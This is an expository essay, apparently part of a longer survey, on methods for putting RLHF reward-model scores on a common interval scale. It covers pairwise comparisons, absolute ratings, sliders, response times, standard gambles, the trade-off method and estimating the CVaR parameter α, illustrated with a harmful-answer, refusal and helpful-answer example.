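Suppose a reward model gives −4 both to a dangerous medical answer and to a clumsy poem. Annotators never compared the two, so the equal scores don't show that they are equally bad. The developer asks annotators which failure they would prefer, and 95% choose the poem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the poem should score about 3 units above the medical answer, so every reward for the poem prompt has to rise by about 3. In principle, 999 such comparisons are enough to link 1,000 prompts in a chain. All rewards then share one zero, and CVaR pooled over prompts no longer depends on arbitrary offsets.

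The question is ambiguous, however. Someone with chest pains is worse off than someone who wants a poem, whatever the model answers, and annotators may take that into account. Measuring each reward relative to the reward for refusing the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for harmlessness, avoids this problem. But it treats all refusals as equally bad, although a refusal is much worse for someone in an emergency than for someone who wants a poem.

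Absolute judgments are another way to set the level. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a person who compares two poor attempts can call them equally good but can't say that both are poor. A person can say this by labeling each attempt "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Suppose people accept a response with probability σ(r(x,y) − t), where the standard t is the same for all prompts. On each of two prompts, the reward model gives the better response a reward of 2. If people accept that response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 12% of the time on the second, the log odds are about 2 and −2, so the second prompt's rewards should be about 4 units lower relative to the first's.

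This works only if people apply the same standard throughout. An annotator who has just read ten terrible answers may accept a mediocre one. Kharyal and colleagues expect such shifts, and their method lets the rating categories split and merge as the agent improves.

Whitfill and Slocum chose willingness to pay partly because it is comparable across prompts. It measures improvements in a common unit but does not determine each prompt's reward offset.

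### Which improvement is larger?

People can also compare differences directly. Is the step from a harmful answer to a refusal larger than the step from a refusal to a helpful answer? According to Baccelli and Mongin, the mathematician Franz Alt proved in 1936 that judgments of this kind can yield a utility with more than ordinal meaning. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved a version that is easy to state. If a person's judgments satisfy their axioms, there is a function v such that

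- the person likes x at least as much as y if and only if v(x) ≥ v(y), and
- the person finds x and y no further apart than z and w if and only if |v(x) − v(y)| ≤ |v(z) − v(w)|.

Any other function with these properties equals a·v + b for some positive a, so v is an interval scale.

Several of the axioms require consistency. The person must be able to rank all outcomes and all gaps without cycles, and neighboring gaps must add up. For example, if the gap from x to y is no larger than that from u to w, and the gap from y to z is no larger than that from w to t, then the gap from x to z must be no larger than that from u to t. Other axioms require a rich supply of outcomes, so that every two outcomes have a midpoint and a finite number of smaller steps can cover any gap. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) later gave simpler and more general conditions and derived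 the earlier theorems from them.

A developer could measure gaps by repeated halving, as the proof does. They would set the harmful answer at 0 and the helpful one at 1, then find a response that people place halfway between them, at 0.5. The midpoint between that response and the helpful answer is at 0.75. If people prefer a refusal to this midpoint, the refusal lies between 0.75 and 1, and the search continues there. Seven halvings locate the refusal to within 1/128.

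With few outcomes, the judgments give only a range for a reward. Suppose there are only three responses, with harm at 0 and help at 1. If people say that the step from harm to refusal is larger than the step from refusal to help, the reward for refusal could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Suppes and Winet note that even six items are too few to satisfy their axioms, though adding items should bring the measurement closer to the ideal.

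Economists long distrusted such judgments. Baccelli and Mongin quote R. G. D. Allen's 1935 objection that no act of choice can express these judgments, so they rest on introspection alone. Suppes and Winet saw little reason to be ashamed of introspection in welfare economics, but they also proposed an experiment based on choices. A housewife receives a toaster and a floor waxer, and may exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which exchange she considers the greater improvement.

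Developers could ask annotators a similar question, in which one user is about to get a harmful answer and another is about to get a refusal. The annotator can replace the harmful answer with a refusal or the refusal with a helpful answer, but not both. Like the original experiment, this assumes that the value of one item doesn't depend on the other. If the two users gave different prompts, the annotators' choices also put the rewards for both prompts in the same unit. The choices don't reveal the offset of each prompt's rewards, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt.

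### Sliders and ratings

A slider asks for the size of an improvement instead of a comparison between two. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and let them set a slider anywhere from −1 (strong preference for one) to 1 (strong preference for the other). Their model of a person without noise is

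slider position = [r(P) − r(Q)]/κ, cut off at −1 and 1,

where κ is the gap at which the person pushes the slider to its end. If someone sets the slider to 0.2 for one pair and 0.6 for another, the second gap is three times the first. At the end of the slider, the answer shows only that the gap is at least κ. This is a drawback for risk-averse objectives, because the largest gaps are the most likely to reach the end.

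In driving simulations, sliders recovered the hidden reward better than choices that included an "about equal" option. After 20 questions, the similarity between the true and learned reward weights was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is a perfect match. Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later slider answers better than ten choices did. But people did not rate the robot behavior learned from sliders significantly higher than the behavior learned from choices, and they found choices slightly easier.

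The answers were also noisy. Wilde and colleagues used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of the error at 0.35, on a scale 2 units long. If errors were independent, a developer would need 49 answers about the same pair to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Wilde and colleagues suggest that their model of the noise may be wrong.

The numbers assigned to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" do not reliably show how far apart the outcomes are in value. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, warn that numbers people assign directly to outcomes could be any increasing transformation of their utility. Kharyal and colleagues therefore use only the order of the ratings. They take one robot run from each category and adjust the reward model until its scores put the runs in the right order. They prove that, if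 the ratings contain no errors, this method accepts exactly those rewards that order the categories correctly. An earlier method pulled the scores in each category toward a fixed midpoint, which can exclude the true reward.

Ratings treated this way can't justify CVaR. But if "bad" means the same thing on every prompt, they put the responses to all prompts in one rough order, which comparisons within a prompt can't do. A quantile pooled over prompts is then meaningful, at least down to the width of a category. In a study with people on two robot tasks, the method did better than the earlier one, although the participants rated very differently, and they reported a low mental workload.

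Evidence on other kinds of feedback comes mostly from simulations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. The last two usually gave the best results. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. It produced ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal intervals, which assumes an even spacing that human ratings may lack. The experiment therefore shows that algorithms can learn from such answers, but it did not test whether people can give them.

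### Response times

People tend to decide faster when the gap between two options is larger, so the time they take may help to measure it. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence at an average rate μ, proportional to the gap in reward, and decides once the evidence reaches a level b in favor of either option. With a standard amount of noise,

log odds of the better option = 2bμ, and average decision time = (b/μ) · tanh(bμ).

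Choices alone determine only the product bμ, but response times make it possible to separate b from μ. Suppose people choose the better response 73% of the time on two prompts, taking an average of 2 seconds on the first and 8 seconds on the second. The log odds are equal, so bμ is too, and when bμ is fixed, the average time is proportional to 1/μ². The gap μ is therefore half as large on the second prompt, and people made up for this by gathering evidence for longer.

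Recording response times could solve the problem of noise that varies by prompt, if the developer can subtract the time people spend reading and if a given reward gap produces evidence at the same rate on every prompt. Xing, who recommends recording them, doubts that attention is so uniform. Response times also don't measure how much a gap matters. People notice an obvious spelling mistake quickly and nearly always, so the model would infer a large gap even if the mistake matters little.

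### One gamble, two unknowns

None of these questions involves risk. The usual way to add risk is to ask people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, which health researchers call the standard gamble. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a person who is indifferent between certain ill health and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death gives ill health a utility of 0.8.

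For a language model, the three outcomes could be a harmful answer, a refusal and a helpful answer. Suppose people prefer the helpful answer to the refusal 73% of the time and the refusal to the harmful answer 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 1 and 3, so with harm at 0 and help at 1, the refusal is at 0.75. A policy that is harmful with probability p and otherwise helpful has an expected reward of 1 − p. It beats always refusing if p is below 25%.

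Suppose a person says they would accept at most a 1% chance of the harmful answer. If they maximize expected utility, their utility for the refusal is 0.99 instead of 0.75. The developer could change the refusal's reward to 0.99, or could keep the Bradley–Terry scale and use CVaR. When p is no greater than α, the policy's CVaR is 1 − p/α. For this to equal the refusal's reward of 0.75 at p = 0.01, α must be 0.04.

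This value depends on that scale. If the refusal is at v, the condition becomes α·(1 − v) = 0.01, and every pair of α and v that satisfies it explains the person's answer equally well. The gamble therefore fixes α and the scale only in combination. Liu and colleagues present α as a parameter for users to set, but the right setting for this person depends on how the reward model happens to space its outcomes.

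A second question can separate the two, if we assume that the person does maximize some CVaR. One model refuses but gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. Another is helpful but gives a harmful answer with probability t. The person is indifferent if

v · (1 − 0.005/α) = 1 − t/α,

which, combined with the first answer, gives t = 0.01 + 0.005·v.

| Position of the refusal, v | α that fits the first answer | Predicted t in the second question |
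|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.25% |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.38% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.45% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.50% |

In theory, the second answer determines v and the first then determines α, but few people could say whether their limit was 1.38% or 1.45%.

An easier question can test whether CVaR describes the person at all. We can ask whether they prefer a model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time to one that always does. With α = 0.04, both models have a CVaR of 0, so anyone who prefers the first is not maximizing CVaR at that α, even if that value fits their answer about refusals perfectly.

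### Measuring utility when people distort probabilities

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method separates utility from attitude to probability without assuming CVaR or any other particular form of caution. Suppose the old version of a model refuses easy questions, and its answers to hard ones cause 1 day of illness. The new version helps with easy questions but does more harm on hard ones. A person says the two versions would be equally good if the new one caused 3 days of illness. The developer then raises the old version's harm to 3 days and asks again, and the person says 7.

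Let s be the weight that the person gives to hard questions and 1 − s the weight of easy ones. The first answer means that

s · [u(1 day) − u(3 days)] = (1 − s) · [u(help) − u(refusal)].

The second answer gives the same equation with 3 and 7 days on the left. Since the right side hasn't changed,

u(1 day) − u(3 days) = u(3 days) − u(7 days).

The weight s has canceled out, so the person may misjudge the probability of a hard question or not know it, as long as they give it the same weight both times. This also holds in rank-dependent theories if the outcomes keep the same order, which they do here because hard questions always have the worse result. Further questions extend the sequence in steps of equal size in utility.

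Once the developer knows the utilities, they can use a standard gamble to measure how the person weights probabilities. To find the refusal's utility, the developer needs a sequence of graded responses from the harmful answer to the helpful one, and two reference outcomes outside that range. If the refusal is three of four equal steps up, its utility is 0.75, and the 1% limit means that h(0.99) = 0.75. This matches CVaR with α = 0.04 at that one probability. If the refusal is 99 of 100 steps up, h(0.99) = 0.99 and the person isn't distorting this probability. Further gambles can trace the rest of h, and Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) developed a way to do this without assuming a formula for it. In health research, *QALYs without bias* also measured utility before probability weighting, to correct the results of standard gambles.

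Wakker and Deneffe tested their trade-off method on imaginary choices between two operations, whose results in years of life depended on which of two diseases the person had. A second experiment used investments that depended on an election. They then asked the same people standard-gamble questions about the outcomes that the trade-off method had assigned utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If people maximized expected utility, the two methods would agree.

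| Utility by the trade-off method | By standard gamble, years of life | By standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The standard gamble gave the middle outcomes higher utilities than the trade-off method did, especially for years of life. Wakker and Deneffe attribute this to people overvaluing certainty and paying too much attention to probabilities when they have to give a probability as their answer. If the same happens with medical answers, a standard gamble would place a refusal too high on the utility scale, and a developer who then applied CVaR would count some of the person's caution twice.

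The trade-off method is harder to use for text than for money or years of life, because it requires finding a response that is worse by just the right amount, whereas a standard gamble only requires changing a probability.

### Learning from decisions that people already make

Developers may not have to ask about gambles if they can watch people make decisions under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If test results always settled the diagnosis, every doctor would make the same decisions, and nobody could tell how they weigh an unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor who minimizes expected loss treats the patient if the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold c,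 and c reveals how the doctor weighs the two errors.

The same analysis fits experts who decide whether a chatbot should answer or refuse when they aren't sure that an answer would be safe. Someone who refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1% places the refusal at 0.99. By Laidlaw and Russell's theorem, an observer can estimate the threshold to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

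log(2/δ)/(p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. For an error of at most half a percentage point with 95% confidence, this comes to 738 decisions if the chance of harm is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and 74 if it is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. If there is no uncertainty, no number of decisions is enough.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people maximize expected utility, so, as with the standard gamble, the observer can mistake a distorted probability for a strong dislike of harm. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some other mistakes, such as a doctor ignoring part of the patient's record.

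### Estimating α from choices

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) estimated α for 792 people who had played a 200-round game. In each round, a person made two choices in a row and then won or didn't, with chances that drifted over time. In the model, people had uncertain estimates of these chances and ranked the options by CVaR. Winning and not winning were the only outcomes, so there was no middle outcome whose position on the scale could be confused with α.

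For 40% of the people, the CVaR model fitted better than a risk-neutral one, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Many of these people had an α below 0.2. To check the method, Gagne and Dayan simulated players with known values of α and then estimated those values. The rank correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.71, which is good enough to separate cautious people from bold ones but not to estimate α precisely. The fit also allowed no value below 0.1, so it could not have found the α of 0.04 in the refusal example.

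Caution is easy to confuse with other traits. A cautious player avoids options they know little about, so they keep choosing a familiar option after it stops paying. A model without risk aversion explains this as a habit of repeating choices or as slow learning. Pessimism can also look like caution. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* studied how mice explore and could not distinguish a low α from an exaggerated belief in danger. Gambles with stated probabilities reduce this problem if people believe those probabilities.

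No published study appears to have asked RLHF annotators to choose between gambles on a model's responses. *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) points out that ordinary preference data may contain no information about risk, because of how the questions are built. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses price lists from behavioral economics, in which a person works through a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option and marks where they would switch. For an assistant that books flights, the list could show when a user would risk a missed connection for a shorter journey. For a chatbot, each row could offer a refusal or a helpful answer, with the answer's chance of harm rising down the list from 0.1% to 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%.

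### How reliable are the answers?

People may not have stable opinions even about simpler questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because the inconsistency leaned in one direction, more answers of the same kind would not average it out. Questions about a 1% chance of harm are probably even harder to answer consistently.

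Wakker and Deneffe recommend cross-checks. The developer can repeat a trade-off sequence with different reference outcomes, and under expected utility the steps should be the same. If they differ, the developer can show the person the contradiction and ask them to resolve it, as decision analysts do with their clients. These checks find inconsistent answers, but a person who has misunderstood a question could still answer consistently.

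*Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* notes that people answer standard gambles differently when the alternative is presented as a gain than when it is presented as a loss. A developer can use both wordings and keep the range of answers. If a person's limit is 1% in one wording and 3% in the other, the refusal's value lies between 0.97 and 0.99 under expected utility. This range is imprecise, but it still rules out the Bradley–Terry value of 0.75, which implied a limit of 25%.

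Questions about gambles also take more time and effort than comparisons. Wakker and Deneffe's experiments took about 20 minutes per person, and they excluded 13 of the 54 people in the experiment about years of life, mostly because of missing or contradictory answers. But such questions are also used outside laboratories. *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* rated the standard gamble among the most promising ways to find the point at which patients are indifferent.

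A developer also doesn't need a gamble for every response. If the reward model orders responses correctly and its rewards mean the same thing on every prompt, gambles on a few typical responses determine a curve that converts rewards into utilities. In the refusal example, the curve converts rewards of 0, 0.75 and 1 into utilities of 0, 0.99 and 1. If a spelling mistake and dangerous advice have the same reward, any such curve gives them the same utility, so the developer needs to ask people separate questions about those cases.

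Finally, people differ in how much risk they accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, 13% to 29% were risk neutral and 6% to 15% were risk seeking, depending on the condition. Suppose one annotator accepts at most a 1% chance of harm and another accepts up to 25%. As with several candidate rewards, the result of averaging their utilities depends on the scale. The average implies a limit of 13% if both annotators' scales put harm at 0 and help at 1, but 1.9% if they put refusal at 0 and help at 1.

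With more annotators, a developer could instead use the median of their stated limits. Each limit is a probability, so the median doesn't depend on how anyone scales the utilities.
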